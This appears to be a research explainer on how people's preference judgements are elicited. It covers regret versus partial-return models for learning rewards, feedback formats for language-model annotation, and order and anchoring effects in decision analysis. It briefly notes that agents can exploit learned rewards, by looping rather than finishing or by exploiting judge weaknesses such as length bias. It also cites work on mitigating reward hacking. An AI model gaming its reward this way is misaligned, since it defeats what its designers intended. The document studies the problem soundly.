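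In this example, the change in expected return is regret with the sign reversed. That is always true when each action has only one possible result, but the two can differ when results depend on chance. Suppose an agent can do nothing, or take a gamble that wins 8 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble loses 1 on average, so doing nothing is better. A clip in which the gamble wins has a change in expected return of 8, which is higher than for doing nothing. But winning and losing clips both have a regret of 1, because the agent made the same bad decision in each.

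### Reading one standard as another

If the person watching the van judges by regret, they nearly always choose B. A system that assumes partial return needs rewards that add up to 5 more for B than for A to match those answers, but the true rewards add up to 1 less for B than for A. More answers will not fix this, since the true rewards fit them badly under that assumption.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) showed in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that the system instead learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is the regret of a single action with the sign reversed. In the van example, each move towards the goal gets 0. A move away gets −2, for the move itself and the extra move needed to make up for it, and the move that collects the coin gets −1. Clip A then totals −5 and clip B totals 0, which is the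 gap that the answers require. The 50 for reaching the goal disappears because the move into the goal is also a best move and so gets 0.

If the system learns the advantages exactly and uses them as rewards, the best action in every state has a reward of 0 and every other action has a negative reward, so the best policy stays the same. The agent also learns faster, because each reward already reflects the action's future effects. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may explain why assuming partial return works well in practice.

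One drawback is that the learned rewards describe a good route on a particular map. If a roadblock closed the usual road, they would still penalize the van for moves that used to be detours, whereas the true rewards would let it plan a new route.

Another problem is that comparisons leave a constant in the reward undetermined. Suppose the learned reward for every step is 1.5 higher. A move away then gets −0.5 and the move back gets 1.5. The van can earn 1 for each round trip, so without discounting it will go back and forth forever. This is a positive circuit like the ones that trapped Knox and Stone's robots, but here it can appear even if nobody gave generous rewards.

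Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 simulations in small grids with simulated answers based on regret. They compared agents that treated the learned function as a reward to accumulate with agents that took the highest-valued action in each state. Performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, they correctly predicted the direction of the difference from whether the learned values around the best available loop had a positive or negative total. A positive loop made the reward-accumulating agent avoid finishing. When every loop was negative, that agent ended the task even if it should have kept going.

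A partial remedy is to include clips that continue past the end of the task and set the reward for each of those extra steps to 0, which gives the learned rewards a reference point. This brought the highest reward in each state closer to 0, but some arbitrary bias towards or against finishing the task remained.

### How people judge without prompting

The main evidence that people lean towards regret comes from Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They recruited people through Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a 10 by 10 grid. Most moves cost $1 and moves on brick cost $2. Coins added $1 and roadblocks subtracted $1. Reaching the destination earned $50, while hitting a sheep cost $50 and ended the game. People practised driving the van and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips.

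The researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people. Because the researchers knew what everything in the game was worth, they could calculate how well each preference model predicted the answers. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the partial return model, compared with 0.69 for always predicting 50%.

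Regret therefore fits better, but neither model fits closely. Regret's loss of 0.57 is equivalent to giving each actual answer a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return. Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable because people could call a pair a tie. The best move was also hard to see from most positions in the game, so people who wanted to judge by regret would often have made mistakes.

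A more direct test used pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return. People tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more. If they had judged only by partial return, where each clip left the van should not have affected their choices.

The choice of model also affected what the system learned from these answers. With small sets of answers, assuming regret led to near-optimal driving more often than assuming partial return did. With large sets, both assumptions worked, but only because the researchers had collected extra comparisons to help partial return. Without those comparisons, assuming partial return led to driving that was worse than moving at random.

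Part of the reason is that partial return can leave out information the system needs. In the gamble, people who always choose the clip with the higher partial return will prefer winning to doing nothing and doing nothing to losing, whether the prize is 8 or 12. The gamble is worth taking only when the prize is 12, so their answers aren't enough to determine the right decision. If people judged by regret, their answers would change when the prize passed 10. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited answers based on regret always contain enough information to find the best policies, and that answers based on partial return sometimes don't.

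They concluded that regret describes people better and is the standard a designer should want people to use. They also suggested that training or interface design could nudge people towards it.

### Changing how people answer

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues followed that suggestion, but tried to move people towards partial return as well as regret. Each of their main experiments used the delivery game and had three groups: a control group, one pushed towards partial return, and one pushed towards regret. The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with each standard, first in the control group and then in the group pushed towards that standard.

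| What the researchers changed | People in each group | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the score | 39 partial return, 43 regret, 42 control | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Trained people to use the standard | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Trained people, then switched games | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changed only the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

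All four increases for partial return were statistically significant. For regret, only displaying the score and training people in the same game had significant effects.

In the first experiment, people saw each clip's partial return or regret next to it while they answered "Which shows better behavior?" The regret display called it the "opportunity cost" and also showed the best possible scores used to calculate it. Nobody told people to use the numbers, but many evidently did. In almost every comparison, the rewards learned from their answers led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned from the control group's. This method can't be used directly in practice, because a designer who could calculate the numbers would already have the reward function and would not need to ask people.

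People do not always follow a number on the screen. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots, with the total reward displayed above each clip to help with close calls. In one type of comparison the paper illustrates, most of them chose the clip with the lower total, because a high-scoring movement can still look clumsy. People in the delivery game had learned that the aim was to make money, which probably made them more likely to follow the displayed figure.

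The training experiment is closer to what a company could do with paid raters. People learned to calculate either the "score so far" (partial return) or the "biggest possible final score", which ranks clips by regret when the clips start in the same place. They practised with feedback and were warned not to use the other score. The final question also named the score they had learned, so the experiment combined training with a change of wording.

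Both kinds of training changed people's answers. After regret training, the learned rewards led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's did. After partial-return training they did so less often, even though the answers fitted the system's assumption much better. A better fit does not help much if the system can't recover the reward from the comparisons people are asked to make. The likely reason for the worse results is that too few comparisons showed one van finishing early, which left the constant in the reward poorly determined. Adding 50 simulated comparisons of that kind improved the results.

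Training would be more useful if people could learn a standard in one task and apply it in another. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore taught people with the delivery game and then had them compare clips from a space game with different rewards. The training carried over for partial return but not for regret. The researchers suspect fatigue, because people in the regret group found it harder to focus and rated themselves worse at working out the score. But that group's average difficulty rating was only 2.4 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult). The researchers also mention that the control group already followed regret fairly closely, which may have left less room for improvement.

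### Changing only the wording

The last experiment in the table kept the teaching and the clips the same and changed only the question:

- Control: "Which path do you prefer?"
- Towards partial return: "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- Towards regret: "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The researchers chose the last two questions by proposing several and voting on them. The "immediate outcomes" question moved answers about ten percentage points towards partial return (p = 0.016), though people still seemed to give some weight to where each clip left the van. The "decision-making" question had no significant effect on the fit with regret (p = 0.69). The share of matching answers fell slightly, although the paper's summary table lists a trend in the intended direction.

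This makes sense if people already take "Which path do you prefer?" as a question about good driving. Asking about decision-making then adds nothing, whereas asking about immediate outcomes means they have to ignore something they would normally consider.

The result for "immediate outcomes" is weaker than its p-value suggests. The tests treat every answer as independent, but the answers came from only nine people, who gave about 50 each. A rise of ten percentage points is about 45 answers, so two or three unusual participants could have produced it. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 people they recruited, mostly for failing to show that they understood the game. The wording might affect a less selected group differently.

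Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then tested question wording in a game with chance, where regret and change in expected return can rank paths differently. They added tunnels that sent the van to a random other tunnel. Entering one was a good decision when the van was far from the goal and a bad one when it was close. Ten people answered the neutral question, ten the one about decision-making, and ten "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to favour the change in expected return.

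Neither new question significantly moved people's answers towards its target. The share of answers that matched regret fell from 65.9% to 61.2% with the question about decision-making. The "start with" question significantly improved how well the answers fit the logistic model based on regret, which was not its target. A designer relying on the apparent meaning of the words would have predicted the opposite pattern.

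The effects on the learned rewards are harder to interpret. In the original game, both new wordings led to near-optimal driving more often than the neutral one. Regret training also seemed to help in the space game. But in two of these three cases, people's answers did not fit the regret model measurably better, so a better fit can't easily explain the improvement. The researchers compared curves but did not run a significance test, and with nine or ten people per group, some of the differences may be due to chance.

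### Did people's preferences stay the same?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express their preferences but not the underlying reward function. In the notation used earlier, the intervention changes P(r | q, u) but not u. This claim is reasonable in the delivery game, because people had learned what everything was worth before the comparisons began, and a question about immediate outcomes does not change those values.

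A survey after the training experiment supports this. The researchers reminded people of the rule they had learned, that the path with the higher score was always better, and asked how often they agreed with it. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), the regret group averaged 6.3 and the partial-return group averaged 4.2. People in the partial-return group followed the rule in about three quarters of their answers despite doubting it, so their answers had changed more than their opinions.

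This also means that people giving those answers were no longer saying which clip they thought was better. "Clip A has the higher score so far" is useful if the system treats it as a statement about the score, but misleading if someone later reuses the data as evidence that people wanted clip A.

One objection is that the interventions only helped people understand the game better. The researchers reply that everyone in the analysis had passed a comprehension test. They also argue that if a group had only understood the rewards better, its answers should have fitted both models best, and no group's did. This rules out better understanding as the whole explanation, but not as part of it. In the training experiment, only 1 of 11 people failed the checks after regret training, compared with 9 of 19 in each of the other groups. In the wording experiment, answers to the question about decision-making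 fitted both models slightly better than the control answers did. That might reflect better understanding, or just that partial return is one component of regret.

The claim is much less certain outside a game that tells people what each outcome is worth. Christiano and colleagues told raters to prefer clips in which a simulated four-legged robot was "standing upright", and the robot learned better than it did from simulated answers based on the task's official reward. The instruction helped by telling people what to value. In a real task, the phrase "immediate outcomes" could also influence what people value if they haven't fully decided what they want, and an experiment with assigned goals could not detect this.

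### Should people fit the algorithm, or the algorithm fit people?

The practical argument for influencing how people answer is that every preference model will be wrong to some extent, and a more accurate one may be too hard to use. Calculating partial return takes only a sum, but to use regret, the system has to estimate the best possible behaviour under each reward function it considers, which means solving a planning problem repeatedly during learning. Rewording a question takes almost no work by comparison. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting separate sets of answers under different standards. For example, one set could show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and another that buying the ticket was a mistake.

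Wording can also influence people in milder ways than teaching them a rule. In the user study in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which involved a robot carrying a mug, some participants first read an explanation that named the feature the system had not yet determined, such as keeping away from a laptop. The explanation tells people what the question is about, but it may also make them give that feature more weight than they otherwise would.

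Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, argue for changing the algorithm. They object to regret because it relies on people knowing how the world works. Suppose a person wants a robot to reach treasure on the right of a grid, and wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right. They will prefer a clip in which the robot goes left. A system that has the correct map and assumes the person does too will conclude that the person wants the robot at the left edge.

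Marklund and Van Roy's alternative is the bootstrapped return:

r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … + V(s_end)

Here V is the person's own estimate of what will follow, right or wrong, and the system learns it from the answers along with the reward. In the treasure example, the mistaken belief becomes part of V, and the reward still describes the treasure. If people judge by partial return, the system can learn that V is 0 everywhere, so this model also works for them. If they judge by regret, the model recovers the right reward only when their beliefs about the world are correct.

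This flexibility requires a lot of data. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5 by 5 grid but disagreed about whether it could pass through the walls. The system learned the same reward from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The wording experiment collected fewer than 450 answers per group in a larger grid, although the reward was much simpler to learn. The simulated people also answered exactly as the model assumed, so the method still needs testing on real people.

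For the delivery game, the evidence favours changing the algorithm over changing the question. Answers to the neutral question matched regret 69.9% of the time, while answers to the question about immediate outcomes matched partial return only 65.2% of the time. A designer who can calculate regret therefore gets a closer match by keeping the neutral question. Training people worked better than rewording the question, but it roughly doubled the time they needed, and the answers of those trained in partial return often didn't match it.

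Choosing different clips can avoid some of the conflict. If both clips start in the same place and run until the task ends, and nothing depends on chance, partial return and regret give the same preference. If the van continues to the goal by the best route after each of the original clips, the totals become 39 for A and 44 for B, so B leads by 5 under either standard. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses complete runs for its simulated comparisons partly for this reason, although this makes it harder to work out which steps made one run better. Real people would also have more to watch. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips taught the system more per comparison but less per frame, so they kept theirs to a second or two.

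## Do different feedback formats teach language models the same preferences?

Different feedback formats often teach language models different preferences. An annotator who scores a chatbot's answers one at a time may reach a different verdict from one who compares two answers side by side. A model trained on either kind of feedback can look better or worse depending on which kind people use to test it.

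Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most language model training treats an answer as a single step, so the different standards for judging a clip, which were a problem in the delivery game, are largely equivalent here. But the feedback format, the annotator's guidelines and the order of the options can each still affect the result.

### From a judgement to a trained model

An annotator sees a prompt, such as a request for a summary, and one or more answers from a language model. Written guidelines explain what to look for, such as accuracy and harmlessness. The annotator then scores each answer or picks the better of two, sometimes with the option to call a tie.

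The developer usually uses these judgements to train a reward model, which scores an answer to a prompt by predicting how favourably annotators would judge it. The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers that score highly. Another method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and adjusts the chatbot directly so that the chosen answers become more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

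Ratings and comparisons need different loss functions. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, trained one reward model on each:

rating loss = (σ(f(y)) − a)²

comparison loss = −log σ(g(A) − g(B))

Here f and g are the two reward models' scores, and σ is the logistic function. In the rating loss, a is the annotator's rating of answer y, rescaled to between 0 and 1 to match the range of σ. The comparison loss is the same as the one for behaviour clips, with A as the preferred answer.

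Suppose an annotator thinks two answers are equally good. If the annotator rates both 6 out of 7, the reward model learns to give them the same score. If the annotator has to choose one, the comparison loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows, so the model learns a difference that the annotator never saw. If the annotator can report a tie, the result depends on how the developer handles ties. Bansal and colleagues discarded them instead of giving each answer half the credit.

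### Ratings against comparisons

Bansal and colleagues had Alpaca-7B, a small language model, write five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. People and another language model, GPT-3.5, rated answers from 1 to 7 and separately compared pairs of them. The researchers then checked whether the higher-rated answer also won the comparison.

| | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
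| Both formats gave the same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| One format gave a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| The formats gave opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The two formats gave different results on nearly 60% of pairs, but most of these differences involved a tie. Ties were common in the ratings because the scores bunched together. About 80% of answers scored above 4, and GPT-3.5 gave most of them a 5 or 6. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time for people and slightly more often for GPT-3.5.

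Some of this is ordinary disagreement between annotators, so the 60% doesn't measure how much the format alone changes people's judgements. Even when everyone used comparisons, one person's verdict matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when just one side called a tie.

People also seem to have judged different things in the two formats. In one example, annotators who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated the answers marked the dense one down for its density and for not following the instructions. In another case Bansal and colleagues describe, density helped in the ratings and accuracy decided the comparison, so there is no simple rule for which quality each format favours. The disagreements were concentrated in pairs that annotators saw as close in quality, where a small change of emphasis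 can change the winner.

To see whether the feedback format affected a finished system, the researchers used each reward model to choose the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new instructions. They tested the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. When people judged by comparison, plain Alpaca won 33.9% of the time. Its win rate rose to 39.2% with the rating-trained reward model and 45.1% with the comparison-trained one.

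When people judged by rating instead, the comparison-trained model lost its lead. It improved on plain Alpaca by 4.3 percentage points, against 5 for the rating-trained model. A gap of 0.7 points on 553 instructions could easily be chance, so this doesn't show that training on ratings was better. But a developer would have seen a clear advantage for training on comparisons only when testing with comparisons too.

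The comparison-trained model had more data, about 46,500 comparisons against 24,600 ratings. That might explain why it did better in one test, but not why its lead depended on the test's format. The same pattern appeared when Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings into comparisons before training, so the different loss functions don't fully explain it either.

### Style, length and order

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested which feedback format makes judges easier to fool, using four open language models as the judges. They found which of two answers a judge preferred, then rewrote the other to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time when it compared the pair directly, but only 9% of the time when it scored each answer separately.

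The rewriting may have improved some of the answers, but the judge saw the same rewrites in both formats, so this can't easily explain the gap. A more serious caveat is that separate scores often tie. In another test, Tripathi and colleagues told the judge to assess only whether answers followed the formatting instructions, and used pairs in which both answers followed all of them. Separate scores were identical for 85% to 93% of the pairs, while direct comparison gave a tie for only 2% to 7%. Ties were correct here, but a judge that gives most answers the same score will also miss small, real differences, a weakness of separate scoring that the researchers acknowledge.

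The number of ties also depends on how researchers count them. Models acting as judges often change their choice when the two answers swap places. Bansal and colleagues treated every such change as a tie and recorded ties in 47% of GPT-3.5's comparisons. Tripathi and colleagues instead combined the judge's probabilities from both orders, which usually left a winner.

Length seems to matter less in ordinary data than in these rewrites. Bansal and colleagues found no discernible difference in length between preferred and rejected answers, whether people or GPT-3.5 chose between them. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), AI judges chose the longer answer in 53.7% of about 149,000 comparisons. But training pushes a model toward whatever raises its score, so a weakness that rarely shows up in ordinary answers can become important once the model learns to exploit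 it.

The effect of answer order also varies. In that 2026 study, judges ranked five answers at a time, so if order had no effect, the answer in each position would have been ranked first 20% of the time. The actual figures ranged from 17.9% to 22.4%. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) reports a larger effect for pairs. Its AI annotators agreed with people's choices 63.0% of the time when the answer people preferred was shown first, and 69.3% when it was shown second.

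Randomising the order would give agreement of about 66%, halfway between the two. Annotators would still tend to favour the second answer, but each answer would be equally likely to appear second, so this tendency would add noise to the labels without favouring either answer. Always putting the newer model's answer second would instead bias the reward model towards newer answers.

### Wording and strength of preference

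An AI annotator's guidelines are part of its prompt, and small changes to them can substantially change its results. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reworded an annotation prompt in several ways that kept its meaning. Replacing words with synonyms changed the results by about 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Turning verbs into nouns changed them by 16.5 points, and the version with rearranged clauses differed from the other versions by 8 to 28 points. The task came from business research and did not involve choosing between chatbot answers, so the effect in preference data could be larger or smaller.

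When people give the feedback, the choice of scale affects how much the developer can learn about weak preferences. Annotators in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) compared pairs of answers on a five-point scale, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first chosen "much better" and 58.6% when they had chosen "slightly better".

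This is a small sample, but it suggests that many slight preferences would change if people were asked again. The researchers therefore tested their models only on the "much better" pairs. If they had only asked people to choose between A and B, they could not have separated the slight preferences from the strong ones, and a reward model would have given both the same weight.

### One answer or a whole conversation

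Annotators usually judge only the last answer in a conversation. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), some projects collect a judgement on every answer, and the conversation then continues from the one the annotator chose. Developers can make each turn a separate training example, but they must take care not to bias the data. The textbook also raises the question of whether the person who wrote the prompt should judge the answers, since that person may reward a model for agreeing with them.

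Judging each turn separately can miss harm that builds up. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) describes a simulation of five-turn conversations in which a language model played the user and rated the answers. Some harmful answers were acceptable individually but made the conversation worse as a whole, so choosing the best answer at each turn could lower the user's overall satisfaction.

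Showing annotators the earlier turns is a smaller change than asking them about the whole conversation, and it seems to have a smaller effect. *AIR* (2025) compared preference data built from single prompts with data built from longer conversations. The longer conversations raised the score on the second turn of MT-Bench, a test of chat ability, by 0.7, a gain the researchers call marginal. Scores on single-turn tests did not improve.

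When people judge several turns together, the distinction between what a conversation achieved and how well the chatbot acted matters again. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods for influencing annotators to be most useful for language models in these longer tasks, but as far as they know, training pipelines have not widely adopted multi-turn preferences.

### Telling people that they are training an AI

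All of these effects come from how a question looks, but people's answers can also depend on how they think those answers will be used. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool found this in a series of experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who only wanted money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers that seem unfair.

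In Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, 217 people each responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, half from other people and half from an AI. The researchers told about half the participants that their choices would train an AI, which they would encounter in a later session. Those participants rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3 for them) than the other participants did, but responded to offers of $4 to $6 in much the same way.

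The test statistics imply that the two groups' acceptance of unfair offers differed by roughly 0.4 standard deviations, a modest effect. A second experiment with 339 people found a larger effect, of about 0.6 to 0.7. In that experiment, people training an AI that only others would meet rejected unfair offers about as often as people training one for themselves. Self-interest therefore can't fully explain the change, although rejecting unfair offers cost participants little. Their bonus was 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents.

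The change also persisted. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which people who had trained an AI were invited to play again, knowing their choices would no longer train it. They kept rejecting more unfair offers, which the researchers interpret as a new habit. If so, a developer who repeatedly collects feedback from the same people may be changing the preferences it is trying to measure.

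In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) made fairness more costly for participants training an AI to respond to offers. Some participants would later make offers to that AI themselves. They could earn more by accepting low offers, both immediately and later, because the AI would learn to accept low offers from them. Participants still rejected unfair offers, and the researchers concluded that they were relying more on intuition than calculation.

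But mentioning AI training may not be enough to change behaviour. In Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), *Opting In?*, participants could agree to AI training and could choose whether to read about how it would use their data. Most agreed, and most did not read. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read rejected more unfair offers. The readers chose to read, though, so they may already have cared more about fairness. The earlier experiments, which assigned people to groups at random and reminded them of the training in every round, are better evidence that the information itself can change behaviour.

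Whether this counts as bias depends on the response model. A system that treats a rejected offer as evidence of how people normally act will overestimate how often they turn down unfair offers. If it instead treats the rejection as a statement about how an AI should behave, the participants may have answered the right question. Chatbot annotators are closer to the second case, since their job is to say which answer is better. They probably resemble the informed participants, because they know they are training a system and have usually read instructions about it. But a game about splitting $10 can't show how much this knowledge changes their judgements.

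### Feedback as a survey

Annotators can follow the same guidelines and still disagree about which answer is better. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl et al., 2025) uses the term "alignment discretion" for the room annotators have to decide which answer is better under a set of principles. Suppose the guidelines say that a chatbot should be helpful and should also refer people to experts. If a user writes that they feel tired all the time, one annotator may prefer an answer full of advice, and another may prefer one that sends the user to a doctor.

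Buyl and colleagues examined two widely used sets of human preference data, hh-rlhf and PKU-SafeRLHF. They measured how much discretion annotators had, which principles annotators put first when principles conflicted, and how often annotators went against the principles for no apparent reason. They found excessive discretion and concluded that annotators often used it arbitrarily. A reward model trained on such data learns an unwritten ranking of principles.

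In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that collecting feedback is partly survey research, because developers gather people's judgements, filter them and combine them into a result. They also compare it to content moderation, because the result determines what a chatbot may say. After reading OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards, they concluded that current practice falls short of survey standards, partly because developers don't adequately define whose views they want to represent or establish that their questions measure what they are supposed to.

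Survey researchers have known for decades that the wording of a question affects the answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two questions about the same policy, one asking whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television and the other whether it should "allow" them. People's answers to the two are inconsistent. Wording affects answers to opinion questions more than answers to factual ones, and most questions about chatbot answers ask for opinions.

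Several survey methods would be easy to use with annotators. The simplest is pretesting, in which researchers try a question on a small group before using it widely and ask people what they thought it meant. This could reveal that some annotators consistently take "helpful" to mean "informative", which repeating the question would not.

Developers can also randomise the order of the answers, as many already do for AI judges. To test the wording, they can run a split-sample test, randomly giving half the annotators one wording and half another, with the same prompts and answers. Any difference between the groups larger than chance would explain must come from the wording, though it would not show which wording was better. The experiment on the wording of questions about behaviour clips was a small test of this kind.

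Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that preference datasets include repeated questions, to find people who have no stable view, and reworded questions, to find views that people form on the spot. They consider it reasonable to train on the choices of someone who prefers answer A in 75% of contexts, because that person may have a weak but real preference. But if the choice changes with the wording or the order, the model would be learning something about the questionnaire. They also accept that many judgements don't need these checks, because one answer is clearly better.

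Such tests cost money, since each extra wording or repeated question takes annotators' time away from new examples. A developer could run them on a small random sample first and extend them only where the results changed.

### Following the effect into a trained model

Kern and colleagues traced a format effect from human annotators to trained models. They randomly assigned 917 people to one of five layouts for labelling tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. One layout put all the options on a single screen. Two others put hate speech and offensive language on separate screens for each tweet, in different orders. In the last two, people labelled all their tweets for one category, then went through them again for the other.

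Everyone labelled tweets from the same set of 3,000, using the same definitions. The share of labels that marked a tweet as hate speech ranged from 26.8% to 33.5%, and the share for offensive language from 51.6% to 59.0%. Both shares were lowest with the single screen. Kern and colleagues suspect that this layout is the most common in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks.

The researchers then trained separate copies of BERT, an older language model, on the labels from each layout. For offensive language, the models from four of the five layouts made very similar predictions, with agreement of 0.86 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The model from the single-screen layout agreed with them less, at 0.68 to 0.75, and was slightly less accurate on labels from all five layouts. For hate speech, no layout's model stood out like this, even though the labels had varied about as much,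 so a change in the labels doesn't always lead to a matching change in the model.

Bansal and colleagues found that models did better when tested on the format they had learned from, but Kern and colleagues found no such advantage. The tasks were quite different, since the first study involved choosing good answers and the second involved sorting tweets into categories. The advantage may not hold for every format.

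Neither study measured how the format of human feedback affects a chatbot. Kern and colleagues used human labels and measured the effect on the trained model, but that model only classified tweets. Bansal and colleagues studied a system that follows instructions, but they trained its reward models entirely on GPT-3.5's judgements because they had too few from people. Their main results come from choosing among Alpaca's answers without retraining it, although they found the same pattern when they fine-tuned it on the chosen answers. The evidence on the ultimatum game, the five-point scale and annotators' discretion covers only people's answers, so any effect on a chatbot is an inference.

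The missing experiment would randomly assign people to two formats, collect enough judgements to train a chatbot on each, and test both chatbots in both formats. Outsiders can't reconstruct it from published data. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected those data. Many new projects avoid the expense of human data by using AI feedback or existing reward models, which may carry over format effects from data the new developers have never seen.

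## Can the starting point and order of questions change which option is chosen?

Yes. In experiments on decision-support methods, the order of the steps changed which option people ended up with, and the first value an analyst suggested shifted the preferences the method recorded. The shift in a single answer is usually modest, but these methods build later steps on earlier answers, so small errors in the same direction can add up.

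Annotators who judge chatbot answers mostly give one verdict at a time, whereas decision analysts ask a person a series of connected questions about a single choice, such as which flat to rent or how to schedule a factory.

### Attributes, value functions and weights

Multi-criteria decision support helps someone choose between options that differ in several ways, called attributes. In multiattribute value theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in 1976, the analyst needs a value function and a weight from the person for each attribute. The value function scores the attribute's levels from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and the weight sets how much that score counts. The option with the highest weighted sum of scores wins, as in the earlier example of flats A and B. That example assumed scores such as 0.9 for cost, but a real analyst would have to elicit the value functions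 behind them.

Midvalue splitting is a common way to measure how much a person values different levels of something, such as rent. If rents range from €700 (score 1) to €1,500 (score 0), the analyst looks for the rent x at which a drop from €1,500 to x is worth as much to the person as a drop from x to €700. That rent scores 0.5. The analyst splits each half in the same way to find the rents that score 0.25 and 0.75, then draws a curve through the points. The analyst usually suggests the first x, rather than asking the person for one, and then adjusts it.

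The analyst can find the weights with the trade-off procedure. Suppose rent is the most important attribute. The analyst describes one flat with the best commute and the worst rent, and another with the worst commute, and asks how far the second flat's rent would have to fall before the two were equally good. If it has to fall to a level that scores 0.6, the weight on commute is 0.6 times the weight on rent.

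Other methods skip the explicit weights and have the person work directly on the options, step by step. Even swaps is one of these.

### Even swaps on three flats

John Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa described even swaps in the late 1990s. In an even swap, the person changes one attribute of an option and makes up for it by changing another, so that the altered option is exactly as good as the original. The aim is to make the options equal in one attribute after another until one option dominates the others, meaning that it is at least as good as the rest in every attribute that still differs.

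Lahtinen, Hämäläinen and Jenytin, in *A Systemic Perspective on Bias Mitigation in Decision Analysis*, use three flats as an illustration:

| | Flat X | Flat Y | Flat Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly rent | €700 | €900 | €800 |
| Size | 30 m² | 40 m² | 35 m² |
| Condition (higher is better) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose the person choosing values an extra square metre at €12 a month and an extra point of condition at €40. They first make every flat 35 m². Flat X gains 5 m², so its rent can rise by €60 to €760. Flat Y loses 5 m², so its rent has to fall by €60 to €840. Flat Y is now more expensive than Z and in worse condition, so the person can cross it off. They then add two points to X to match Z's condition, which raises X's rent by €80 to €840. Flat Z is otherwise identical and costs €800, so the person chooses Z.

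The person never had to state a weight, and each question involved only two attributes. But they could have made the trades differently, by changing Z to match X instead or by expressing every trade in square metres. Someone who answers perfectly would choose Z in every case.

### How small biases add up

People's answers to such questions are prone to two biases. Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. The measuring stick bias, also known as scale compatibility, means giving extra weight to the attribute in which the answer is stated. When the person says how much more rent a bigger flat X would justify, they answer in rent, and rent is also the attribute that gets worse. Both biases therefore lead them to give each extra euro too much weight and settle on too small a rise.

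Suppose an attribute's weight is multiplied by 1.3 when it is the measuring stick, and by 1.2 when it is the loss. For the extra 5 m², the person then accepts a rent rise of 60 / (1.3 × 1.2), or about €38, instead of €60. For the better condition, they accept €51 instead of €80. Flat X ends up at €790, which is cheaper than Z, so the person picks the wrong flat.

If the person had got either swap right, X would have ended above €800 and Z would still have won.

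If the same person, with the same biases, instead changes Z to match X, Z loses 5 m² and two points of condition, and its rent falls to compensate. The losses are now in size and condition, but rent is still used to measure the trade-offs, so the two biases act in opposite directions. The rent falls by €55 and then €74, close to the correct €60 and €80.

| | Flat X | Flat Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
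| No bias, X changed to match Z | €840 | €800 | Z |
| Biased, X changed to match Z | €790 | €800 | X |
| Biased, Z changed to match X | €700 | €671 | Z |

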